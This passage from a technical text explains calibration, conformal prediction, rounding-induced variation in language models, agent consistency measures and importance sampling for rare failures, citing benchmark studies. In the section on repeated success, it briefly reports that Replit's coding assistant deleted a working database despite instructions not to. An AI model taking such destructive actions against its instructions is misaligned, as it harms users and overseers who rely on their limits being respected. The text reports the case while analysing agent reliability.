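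Suppose the company has 1,000 invoices and a new model whose error rate is either 1% or 10%, with equal probability. The clerk again makes no errors. The average error rate of 5.5% is above the 4% threshold, so without more information the clerk should read everything, at a cost of £2,000. If the company knew the error rate, it would accept the model's answers at 1%, for £500, and have the clerk read everything at 10%, for £2,000. The average cost would then be £1,250, so knowing the error rate is worth £750.

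A test on 50 invoices leaves some uncertainty about the model's error rate. By Bayes' theorem, the company should switch to the model if the model makes at most one error in the test. A model with an error rate of 1% passes 91% of the time, and one with an error rate of 10% passes 3% of the time. The test lowers the expected cost to £1,368, so it is worth £632, which is more than the £100 it costs to have the clerk check the 50 invoices. If the company had only one invoice to process, the same test would be worth 63 pence.

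Now suppose the company knows that half the invoices are easy, with an error rate of 1%, and half are hard, with an error rate of 10%, but cannot tell which are which. A randomly chosen invoice again has an error probability of 5.5%, and the best decision is again to use the clerk. This time the test is worthless because no result would change that decision. A scanner that identified the hard invoices would be worth up to £750, since the company could then accept the model's answers on the easy ones.

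The value of data also depends on how one collects them. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that the expected reduction in uncertainty is well defined only given a loss, a learning method and a policy for gathering the data. In practice the model usually has to simulate the data it might receive, and they expect larger errors when it simulates more data. An inaccurate model can therefore give wrong estimates of which data would correct it.

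Even rough estimates can be useful. Bickford Smith and colleagues describe active-learning experiments, in which an algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled. Choosing by mutual information gave better predictions than choosing by total entropy, possibly because some of the most uncertain examples have nearly random labels, from which a model would learn little.

### Calibration

All these calculations go wrong if the stated probabilities are wrong. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that among the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.9, for instance, 90% are right. To measure this, a tester collects cases with known answers, sorts them into bins by stated probability, and compares each bin's average probability with its share of right answers. For 1,000 invoices the result might be:

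| Invoices | Average stated probability | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 300 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases n_b in each bin b:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{share right}_b - \text{stated probability}_b\big| .$$

Here it is 0.052. The largest bin has the smallest gap, but that gap causes the largest loss. The stated probability of 0.98 implies 12 errors in the bin's 600 answers, at a cost of £600, so the abstention rule accepts them all. The actual 30 errors cost £1,500, whereas having the clerk read the same invoices would have cost £1,200. Replacing 0.98 with the observed 0.95 would correct the decision, as long as future invoices resemble those in the test.

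The calibration error is an estimate, and chance makes it positive even for a perfectly calibrated model, which would score about 0.01 on average with these bin sizes. The estimate also depends on the choice of bins, because overconfidence and underconfidence within one bin can cancel.

A calibrated model may still be useless for deciding when to abstain. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who always gives a 30% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. A more direct test is to use the model's probabilities to choose actions, then add up the resulting losses on cases with known answers. Bickford Smith and colleagues derive their scoring rule for predictions this way.

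### Prediction sets with a chosen coverage

Another approach does not require the model's probabilities to be right. Instead of one answer, split conformal prediction gives a set of answers that contains the truth with a probability chosen beforehand. It needs a score s(x, y) that is high when the answer y fits the input x badly, such as one minus the model's probability for y. It also needs n calibration cases that played no part in training. For a target coverage of 1 − δ, the procedure is:

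1. Calculate the score of the true answer in each calibration case, and sort the scores.
2. Take as the cut-off the score in position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, counting from the smallest.
3. For a new input, include every answer whose score is at or below the cut-off.

With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.93. The set for a new photograph then contains every label with a probability of at least 0.07. If the model gives 0.60 to cat, 0.30 to fox, 0.08 to dog and 0.02 to wolf, the set is cat, fox and dog.

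The proof takes a few lines. Add the new case's true answer to the 99 calibration cases, which makes 100 scores. If the new case is no different in kind from the others, its score is equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions. The set contains the truth when that position is among the first 90, which has a probability of exactly 90% if there are no ties. (Ties can only raise it.)

This argument holds however good or bad the model is, but a bad score produces large sets. If the scores were random numbers and there were ten possible labels, the sets would contain about nine of them on average.

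The argument holds only if the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability is the same in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but calibration cases from last year may not be exchangeable with a new case from this year.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. Long-run coverage varies from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points for sets of 99 cases and about 1 point for sets of 999. A target of 99% coverage requires at least 99 calibration cases, because with fewer the required position is beyond the last score and the prediction set has to include every possible answer.

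More importantly, the guarantee averages over inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call this marginal coverage and distinguish it from conditional coverage, which would hold for each input x separately. Suppose the sets contain the truth for 98% of patients in a group that makes up nine tenths of the total, and for 18% of the rest:

$$0.9 \times 0.98 + 0.1 \times 0.18 = 0.90 .$$

The 90% guarantee holds even though the sets are nearly always wrong for the smaller group, so a patient cannot use it to judge how reliable the result is in her own case. A hospital that can name the groups in advance can calibrate each one separately, which gives every group its own 90% guarantee but requires enough cases from each. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee conditional coverage for inputs that never repeat exactly, unless its sets are too large to be useful.

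The same problem arises when acting on sets that contain one answer and abstaining on sets that contain several. If half of all sets contain a single answer, these could be right 82% of the time while the larger sets contain the truth 98% of the time. The average would still be 90%, but the company would be acting only on the less reliable half. It has to check the error rate of the single-answer sets directly.

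### Coverage when conditions change

If the calibration cases come from a distribution P and the new case comes from Q, coverage can fall by at most the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. A distance of 0.05 reduces a 90% guarantee to 85%.

In the hospital example, suppose the smaller group grows from a tenth of the patients to half, while coverage within each group stays the same. The distance is 0.4, so the guarantee falls to 50%. The actual coverage is 58%, the average of 98% in the larger group and 18% in the smaller.

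A classifier that always gives only its best label in effect produces prediction sets with one member, so the coverage of those sets equals the classifier's accuracy. For the facial expression networks that Inoshita and Ueno tested in 2026, a coverage guarantee based on the first collection of faces would therefore have been about 15 percentage points too high for the second.

If only the mix of inputs has changed, and the analyst knows how, giving more weight to the kinds of calibration cases that have become more common can restore the average coverage. If the calibration set has 90 cases from the larger group and 10 from the smaller one, each of the 10 needs nine times the weight of each of the 90 to match the new half-and-half mix. The weighted sample is then only about as informative as 36 equally weighted cases. Reweighting cannot help if the relation between inputs and outcomes has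 also changed. An analyst who knows only how far conditions may move has to plan for the worst change within that distance.

### How often language models guess

A language model can abstain by replying that it does not know. A test by Jackson and colleagues at the model-testing company Artificial Analysis measures how often models do so. The models answer without search or other tools and are instructed to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. The guessing rate, which the company calls the hallucination rate, is the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not fully correct, including partly correct answers and refusals.

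The test also gives a net score of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, scaled to a maximum of 100. More generally, if a wrong answer loses k points, answering pays on average when

$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{k}{1+k} .$$

Under the test's own rule, k is 1 and a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. Ordinary accuracy has k = 0, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Jackson and colleagues cite earlier claims that models learn to guess from such tests. Compared with using the clerk in the invoice example, a right answer saves £2 and a wrong one loses £48, so k is 24 and the required probability is 0.96, as before.

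At first, few models scored higher than the zero they would have got by refusing every question. Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025 did so. GPT-5 at its high setting scored below zero because it got 39% of the questions right and gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, or 49% of all the questions.

The company later revised the test. The current version has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000, and according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, its scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. The figures for three models in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from October, show very different habits. The shares of wrong answers, and the share of right answers for Claude Opus 5.5, follow from the published rates and net scores:

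| Model | Right | Wrong | Guessing rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 |

Claude Opus 5.5 gets the most questions right, and it would be the best of the three if a wrong answer loses less than about half a point. Carbon is best for penalties between about half a point and about four points, and Argon is best above that. At the invoice company's penalty of 24, Argon would do about as well as a model that never answered, and the other two would do much worse.

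Newer models do not always guess less. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guessing rate on the old version of the test fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. On the new version, its rate was 50% in October. In November, the rate was 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). All these figures are for maximum effort.

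A high guessing rate does not prove that a model's confidence is poorly calibrated. Even a well-calibrated model that answers whenever its confidence exceeds 50% will sometimes be wrong, and of Claude Opus 5.5's answers that were either right or wrong, about four in five were right. The instructions also do not specify how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention, so each model has to use its own threshold for answering. A better test would state the penalty for a wrong answer, vary it, and check whether the model abstained more often as the penalty rose.

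When a model declines to answer a question, a system with a search tool can look up the answer, but a confident wrong answer gives the system no cue to search. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models which know little but rarely guess may suit such systems well. Their example is Claude 4.5 Haiku, which answered only 16% of the original questions correctly but had a guessing rate of 26%.

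## Language models and agents that answer differently each time

A language model may answer a question on one attempt and decline it on the next, and its answers can also differ. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) distinguish variation caused by deliberate random sampling from variation caused by numerical differences that persist at temperature zero.

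### Rounding errors that change the text

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Many language models run in a 16-bit format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 1 and 0.0016 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and the total rounds down to 1 again after adding 0.0027.

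A graphics processor (GPU) splits each long sum into parts and adds them up in parallel. How it splits them can depend on the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, so one user's request can change the rounding in another user's answer. The changes are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. Joshi and colleagues imagine a model completing a recipe that reads "sugar, flour, and", with a probability of 0.500 for eggs and 0.499 for butter. A slight change in rounding puts butter first, and the rest of the recipe may then differ too.

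Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on four small open models at temperature zero. They ran each model on 12 hardware set-ups, which differed in the type and number of GPUs and in the batch size. The standard deviation of the score across set-ups, in percentage points, on 30 problems from the AIME mathematics competition was:

| Model | BF16 | FP16 (16 bits, finer rounding) | FP32 (32 bits) |
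|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 |

With 30 problems, one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points, so 9.2 points correspond to about three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was at most 1.6 points. As with the chemistry classifiers, though, the average can stay steady while many individual outputs change. On the 500-problem set, the first model's text differed between set-ups for more than 90% of the problems in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

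The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, and longer outputs give rounding more chances to change a token. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing, a 200-token answer would change 18% of the time and a 10,000-token answer almost always. Answer length also varied on the competition problems in BF16, with an average standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens for the reasoning models and about 200 or less for the other two.

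Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, compared the probabilities of tokens across runs, rather than the generated text. They ran each of ten questions 50 times, alongside other questions chosen at random, and recorded the probabilities of the ten most probable tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The large changes were in probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9.

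The reason lies in how scores become probabilities. If only two tokens compete, a small change δ in the difference between their scores changes the probability p of the first by about

$$p(1-p)\,\delta .$$

With δ = 0.1, a probability of 0.5 rises to 0.525, while one of 0.99 rises only to 0.991. Fu and colleagues found similar variation in models from different companies and of very different sizes. They suggest that a single run may be enough to estimate how vulnerable an answer is, because its token probabilities show the near ties.

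The two studies found opposite effects of batch size. Fu and colleagues, using one GPU, found more variation with larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues, using two or four, found more with smaller ones. Until someone explains the difference, an operator can't count on larger or smaller batches to make answers more stable.

Both groups also think rounding matters when the software samples. For a single token, though, rounding adds nothing to the spread of outputs as long as it leaves the token's average probability unchanged. If rounding moves a token's probability to 0.475 or 0.525 equally often, the software still picks that token half the time. Yuan and colleagues drew 16 random answers to each competition problem and found that the average score had a standard deviation of up to 1.9 points across set-ups, which they attribute largely to limited precision. But the average score on 480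 random answers (16 for each of 30 problems) can have a standard error of up to 2.3 points from sampling alone, so chance could explain all of the variation they found.

### Should the variation be removed?

In a widely discussed 2025 blog post, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued for removing numerical variation. According to Joshi and colleagues, the post treats the variation as a bug and presents software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch. A developer can then tell whether a changed answer comes from a changed model. Exact repetition also helps when a model learns from its own outputs, because the copy that generates the text and the copy being trained must assign that text the same probability.

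According to Yuan and colleagues, removing the variation by running everything in FP32 takes twice the memory and time of BF16. They propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits just before each calculation. This uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of the answers differed between set-ups.

Joshi and colleagues disagree, arguing that a language model represents a probability distribution over answers, and that a single answer at temperature zero hides it. An answer with a probability of 51% looks the same as one with a probability of 99%. If the model gives a dangerous reply 1% of the time when sampled, a test at temperature zero would probably miss it, whereas 100 samples would have a 63% chance of including at least one.

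Joshi and colleagues' experiment on 17 models is less convincing than this argument. They took four standard language tests, rewrote the questions without changing the right answers, and divided accuracy on the rewritten questions by accuracy on the originals. For Claude, this ratio was 0.79 to 0.82 with one temperature-zero answer and 0.85 to 0.91 with a majority vote over ten samples. They credit the gain to randomness, but they compared ten answers with one. For a one-word label, a vote over many samples should tend towards the most probable word, which temperature zero already picks, so the gain is hard to interpret without knowing how much text the models wrote before giving their labels.

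The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A computer's random numbers come from a seed, so software that fixes the seed and the order of additions can draw ten varied answers today and the same ten tomorrow. Joshi and colleagues accept exact repetition for debugging and some kinds of training, but object to making it the normal way of using and testing models. It makes sense to keep the sampling and, where practical, remove the rounding differences, since they contain no information about the question.

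### Measuring disagreement in meaning

If a model names a different composer each time someone asks who wrote a certain opera, it probably hasn't learned the answer. A model that names the same composer each time may have learned either the right answer or a mistake. Comparing responses word by word would exaggerate the disagreement, because the same answer can be worded in different ways.

Semantic entropy deals with this last problem. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal made it widely known in 2024 with an article in *Nature* about detecting invented answers. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

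1. Sample several answers to the same question, for instance ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, which another language model can judge.
3. Take each group's share of the answers as the probability of that meaning.
4. Calculate the entropy of these probabilities.

Suppose a model is asked ten times which river flows through Vienna, and it answers "the Danube" four times, "it's the Danube" three times, "the Danube River" twice and "the Rhine" once. Treating every wording as different gives an entropy of 1.85 bits. Grouping the answers by meaning gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and an entropy of 0.47 bits. An operator could have the system answer when the second entropy is low and look for help when it is high.

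This rule works if the question has exactly one right answer and the model's mistakes vary. If someone asks for an animal that lives in the desert and the model gives eight different ones equally often, the semantic entropy is 3 bits, although every answer is right. But if someone who wants to know about tennis asks who won the championship in 2024 without naming the sport, the model may give the same football answer ten times, with an entropy of zero.

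### Evidence from questions with several answers or meanings

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested both situations. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions and had people check them. In each set, one question had a single right answer, one had several acceptable answers, and one lacked a detail needed to answer it. Five models answered every question.

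They scored 16 uncertainty measures by discarding the most uncertain answers first and watching how the accuracy of the rest improved. A score of 1 means that the measure was as good as knowing which answers were wrong, and 0 means that it was no better than discarding at random. The averages for three of the measures were:

| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions | All three kinds |
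|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Probability of the answer's text | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

All 16 measures did worse when the questions had several answers or lacked a detail. Semantic entropy lost about a quarter of its advantage over chance but was still of some use. Surprisingly, it was hardly better than the probability of a single answer, which needs no extra samples. The extra computation for repeated sampling and grouping would be hard to justify for these short factual questions.

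Goloburda and colleagues counted a reply to an unclear question as right only if it asked for the missing detail. The models almost never asked, so a good measure had to assign high uncertainty to nearly every reply. Instead, the uncertainty scores for these replies tended to be lower than those for wrong answers to clear questions. An operator who set a threshold using clear questions would therefore accept many of them.

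According to Goloburda and colleagues, *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) found that uncertainty measures can perform little better than chance when questions have more than one answer. For example, a model that gives two answers equally often has a semantic entropy of 1 bit. It is always right if both answers are acceptable, and wrong half the time if only one is. Like the entropy formula for ensembles, semantic entropy uses only the model's own outputs, so it can't distinguish these cases.

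*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses three artificial worlds whose true probabilities can be calculated exactly. In one, a program decides whether a journal accepts a paper, using eight qualities and a hidden random adjustment. A language model reads a short description, which may leave out some of the qualities, and states the probability of acceptance. For one such description, the correct probability is 0.860.

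The benchmark shows how far a model's stated probabilities can be from the true ones, but it does not test semantic entropy, so it is not direct evidence against that method. Dai and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and stated probabilities. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the average divergence in the journal world was 0.199 with no solved examples and 0.411 with 50, so more evidence about the world made its probabilities worse. If the true probability were 50%, those divergences would correspond to stating 79% and 87%. For another model, Jev, the average divergence fell from 0.248 to 0.203 with more evidence. Testing semantic entropy on the same cases would show directly whether the variation in a model's answers matches the true variation.

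### Measuring interpretations instead of answers

*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) starts from an existing, more direct method for unclear questions. The method asks a model to write several clarified versions of a question, answers each one, and splits the uncertainty with the ensemble formula. The clarifications replace the ensemble members, and the mutual information between clarification and answer measures the ambiguity.

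The question "When did *The Office* end?" could refer to the British or the American television series. If the two meanings are equally likely and the model gives the correct date for each, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the model has learned only the American date and gives it in both cases, the mutual information is zero, although the question is equally ambiguous. The mutual information can also indicate ambiguity that doesn't exist, because a model that is sensitive to wording may give different answers to two clarifications with the same meaning.

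Nahum and colleagues avoid both errors by leaving out the answers. Their method groups the clarified questions by meaning, optionally uses a model to estimate how likely each meaning is, and then calculates the entropy of the groups. They prove that the answers add no information about the ambiguity if each meaning leads to one definite answer and no two meanings share an answer.

On three collections of questions, Nahum and colleagues' best version gave an unclear question a higher score than a clear one about 63% of the time, compared with 61% for the best method that used answers and 50% for chance. The gain in accuracy is small, and a system that relied on either method would often ask for clarification unnecessarily or fail to ask when it should. The new method's more impressive advantage is that it generated between 4 and 26 times fewer tokens. It doesn't cover the question about desert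 animals, which has only one meaning, because Nahum and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases.

In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) detect unclear medical questions before a model answers them. They had a language model rewrite clear exam questions so that they left out details, used vaguer terms or contradicted themselves slightly. Four open models answered the rewritten questions less accurately. The researchers then trained a linear classifier to recognise the unclear versions from the model's internal activity after it had read the question. A system that used this classifier to decide when to ask for clarification before answering was 9.48% more accurate on average than the alternatives tested. The classifier may partly have learned to recognise the rewriting model's style, so a hospital would need to test it on real patients' questions.

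### Repeated success and consistency

An agent that carries out tasks has more chances to vary than a model that answers a question, because each action changes what it sees next. Two agents could each succeed in 50% of runs, with one always solving the same half of the tasks and failing the rest, and the other solving each task half the time. Their users would have very different experiences, but the average success rate doesn't show this.

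A measure written pass^k does distinguish them. It is the probability that k runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over T tasks. If the agent succeeds on task t with probability p_t, and runs are independent, then

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k} .$$

For eight runs, this measure is 50% for the first agent and 0.4% for the second. The older measure, pass@k, requires only one success in k attempts. With eight attempts, it is 50% for the first agent and 99.6% for the second.

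In practice, a tester runs each task n times, counts c successes, and calculates the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k} .$$

When nine of ten runs succeed, 9 of the 45 possible groups of eight runs contain only successes, so the estimated chance that eight runs all succeed is 20%. Raising the observed success rate of 0.9 to the eighth power would give 43%, but this shortcut overestimates the chance on average.

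Rabanser and colleagues use a different measure, outcome consistency, which depends on the observed success rate p̂_t of each task:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (2\hat p_t - 1)^2 .$$

It is 1 if every task always succeeds or always fails, and it approaches 0 over many runs if every task succeeds half the time. It therefore rewards consistent failure as much as consistent success:

| Agent | Average success | pass^8 | At least one success in 8 | Outcome consistency over many runs |
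|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same half | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Solves every task half the time | 50% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 0 |
| Solves every task 90% of the time | 90% | 43% | over 99.9% | 0.64 |
| Always fails | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 |

Rabanser and colleagues chose this to keep consistency separate from ability, so the measure should always be reported with the success rate. It also depends on the number of runs. With five runs per task, the second agent would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because chance alone makes the observed success rates differ from one half.

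Which of the two 50% agents is better depends on what happens after a failure. An engineer can find out which tasks the first agent fails and give those to a person. The second agent is more useful if failed attempts do no harm and a program can recognise success, since eight attempts almost always include a good one. But retrying cannot undo some failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a working database despite instructions not to. They conclude that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

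### Fifteen models in repeated runs

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA contains 165 tasks that involve searching the web and handling files. In τ-bench, an agent serves airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

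Besides running each task five times unchanged, they reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, and used another language model to check for broken rules. They calculated twelve measures from the results. Their overall score averages consistency, robustness to these changes, and the accuracy of the stated confidence. They report safety separately because an average would hide rare but severe violations.

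Over 24 months of releases, the overall score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Outcome consistency remained low. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions each time but in a different order, and the amount of computation varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

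Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well. Surprisingly, they had more trouble with reworded instructions, although a person would find a broken tool harder to deal with than a change of wording. Stated confidence matched the average success rate more closely in recent models, but on GAIA it was no better a guide to which tasks had failed, and in some of the newest models it was a worse one. Recent models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation in every model was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

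The conclusion that reliability has barely improved depends partly on how Rabanser and colleagues define reliability. If an agent's success rate on every task rises from 10% to 50% and then to 90%, its outcome consistency falls from 0.64 to 0 and then returns to 0.64, while its pass^8 rises from practically zero to 0.4% and then to 43%. A user would see a large improvement, but the consistency score would be no higher than at the start. The robustness scores also have little room to improve where most models are already close to the maximum.

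The trend is also hard to interpret because the reasoning models ran at their providers' default temperatures, which users can't change. Some of their inconsistency may therefore come from sampling, which the older models didn't use. That would make the newer models look worse than they would under the same settings.

Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that a good enough model would automatically be reliable. They agree that this is true of a model that never fails, but point out that current agents are far from that and that two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways. They acknowledge that their evidence is narrow because they used only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, came out before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so their results do not show how consistent the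 latest agents are.

### Why agents succeed once and then fail

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of inconsistency in agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. One strong agent, built on GPT-5, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten, so its results varied between runs on about 42% of the tasks.

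Randomness in the software explained only a small part of the differences between runs. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran three smaller models at temperature zero, with software that prevents the batch from affecting the result. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. Each model still failed on some tasks that it had solved in another run. Because this setup removed the model's own randomness, the remaining differences presumably began on the computer it was using, where a window may open slightly later in one run than in another.

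They then changed the conditions for three stronger models. The shares of tasks solved in three runs out of three were:

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Small visual changes to the screen | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Up to five retries, told only that it had failed | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
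| Up to five retries, with an explanation | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

Visual changes unrelated to the task significantly reduced repeated success only for Claude. Clearer instructions helped all three models, though they helped Kimi only slightly. Many of the original instructions had several reasonable readings, but the grading program accepted only one. An agent could therefore do something sensible each time and pass only when it happened to choose the accepted reading.

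Most of this gain came from succeeding more often, not from varying less. For GPT-5, clearer instructions raised the success rate in single runs from 57.6% to 68.1%. The gap between that rate and the share of tasks solved in all three runs shrank only from 12.2 to 10.5 points, and for Kimi it grew. The gain is also an optimistic estimate, because Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues wrote the clearer instructions using the grading program, and the simulated user who explained the failures could see that program's results. Real users often don't know in advance which detail will matter.

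The last cause Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues studied was the agent's choice of plan. Starting from the clearer instructions, they compared an agent's successful and failed runs, used the comparison to write a plan, and gave it to the agent for the next runs. After two rounds, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 57.6% to 65.1% for GPT-5 and from 38.2% to 42.4% for Kimi. For Claude, it fell from 67.3% to 63.2% after one round, then rose to 66.2% after the second. They suspect that the program comparing the runs missed part of what happened, because Claude often solves tasks by writing code, whose effects do not always appear on the screen.

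## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

Ten runs of a task will almost certainly expose an agent that fails on a third of its attempts, but they will almost never expose one that fails once in 100,000. To work out what a clean test does prove, let p be the failure probability. The chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, a clean result would be surprising, so the 95% upper limit on p is the solution of

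$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{which is approximately}\qquad p = \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean trials, the failure probability could still be 0.003, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. A single failure among the 1,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.0047.

Safety engineers often work to much lower limits. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. They also cite Safety Integrity Level 4 (SIL 4), the strictest level in the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic safety systems (IEC 61508), and give its limit as a dangerous failure probability of 1 in 100,000. For systems that act only on demand, such as emergency shutdowns, the standard sets a looser limit than they report, since SIL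 4 covers average failure probabilities from 1 in 100,000 up to 1 in 10,000.

If failure-free trials are the only evidence, it would take about 30,000 of them to support an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate, and 300,000 to support 1 in 100,000. Supporting the aviation target this way would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophic error, or 342 years of continuous flying by 1,000 aircraft. Measuring the failure rate itself by ordinary sampling takes even more trials than setting an upper limit on it.

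A tester may know which inputs are likely to cause failures and how close each success came to failing. A count of passes and failures leaves out both, but methods for estimating rare failures use at least one.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws inputs from a distribution q that makes failures common, then corrects for having done so. If φ is the input distribution in use and g is the performance function, the failure probability is

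$$P_f = E_{X\sim q}\!\left[\mathbf{1}\{g(X)\le 0\}\,\frac{\varphi(X)}{q(X)}\right].$$

Each failure counts in proportion to how much rarer the input is in use than in the test.

Suppose a model misreads every invoice in one rare currency, which accounts for 1 invoice in 100,000, and reads all the others correctly. A tester who suspects this takes half the test invoices from that currency and half from the ordinary mix. Invoices in the rare currency are then 50,000 times as common in the test as in use, so the tester weights each failure by 1/50,000, or 0.00002. Out of 1,000 test invoices about 500 fail, and the estimated failure rate is 500 × 0.00002 / 1,000 = 0.00001, with a standard error of about 3% of its value. Ordinary sampling would need 100 million invoices to be as precise.

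Suppose the model also misreads every invoice with a handwritten correction, which is 1 invoice in 10,000, and the tester doesn't know this. The true failure probability is then 0.00011. About 95% of such tests contain no corrected invoice from the ordinary half, so their estimate is 0.00001, which is 11 times too low. Most of the rest contain one, which counts as two failures, so their estimate is 0.002, which is 18 times too high. The average over many tests is right, but each estimate is badly wrong, including the most common one, which looks precise.

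In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a program to find failure-prone inputs. They varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. Failures clustered on a few values. For the model gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, 82% of the failures on a problem about coloured balls occurred when one of the fractions was 2/7. The program uses a procedure called the cross-entropy method. It runs a batch of versions, records which values appear in the failures, makes those values more common in the next batch, and repeats.

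In the best case, the resulting importance sampling needed 156 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling for an equally precise estimate. The gain depends on how strongly the failures cluster. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on another problem, the gain was 3.7-fold when the final answer was a majority vote of four attempts and 16.4-fold with sixteen, because voting removes scattered errors and leaves the systematic ones. The estimates also distinguished two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate on one problem, with failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

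The method can learn only from failures it has already found, so a batch without any gives it no basis for changing the next one. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures to study. Most of the failure rates they measured precisely were between 0.01% and 0.1%, well above the 0.001% implied by the "five nines" (99.999% success) in their title.

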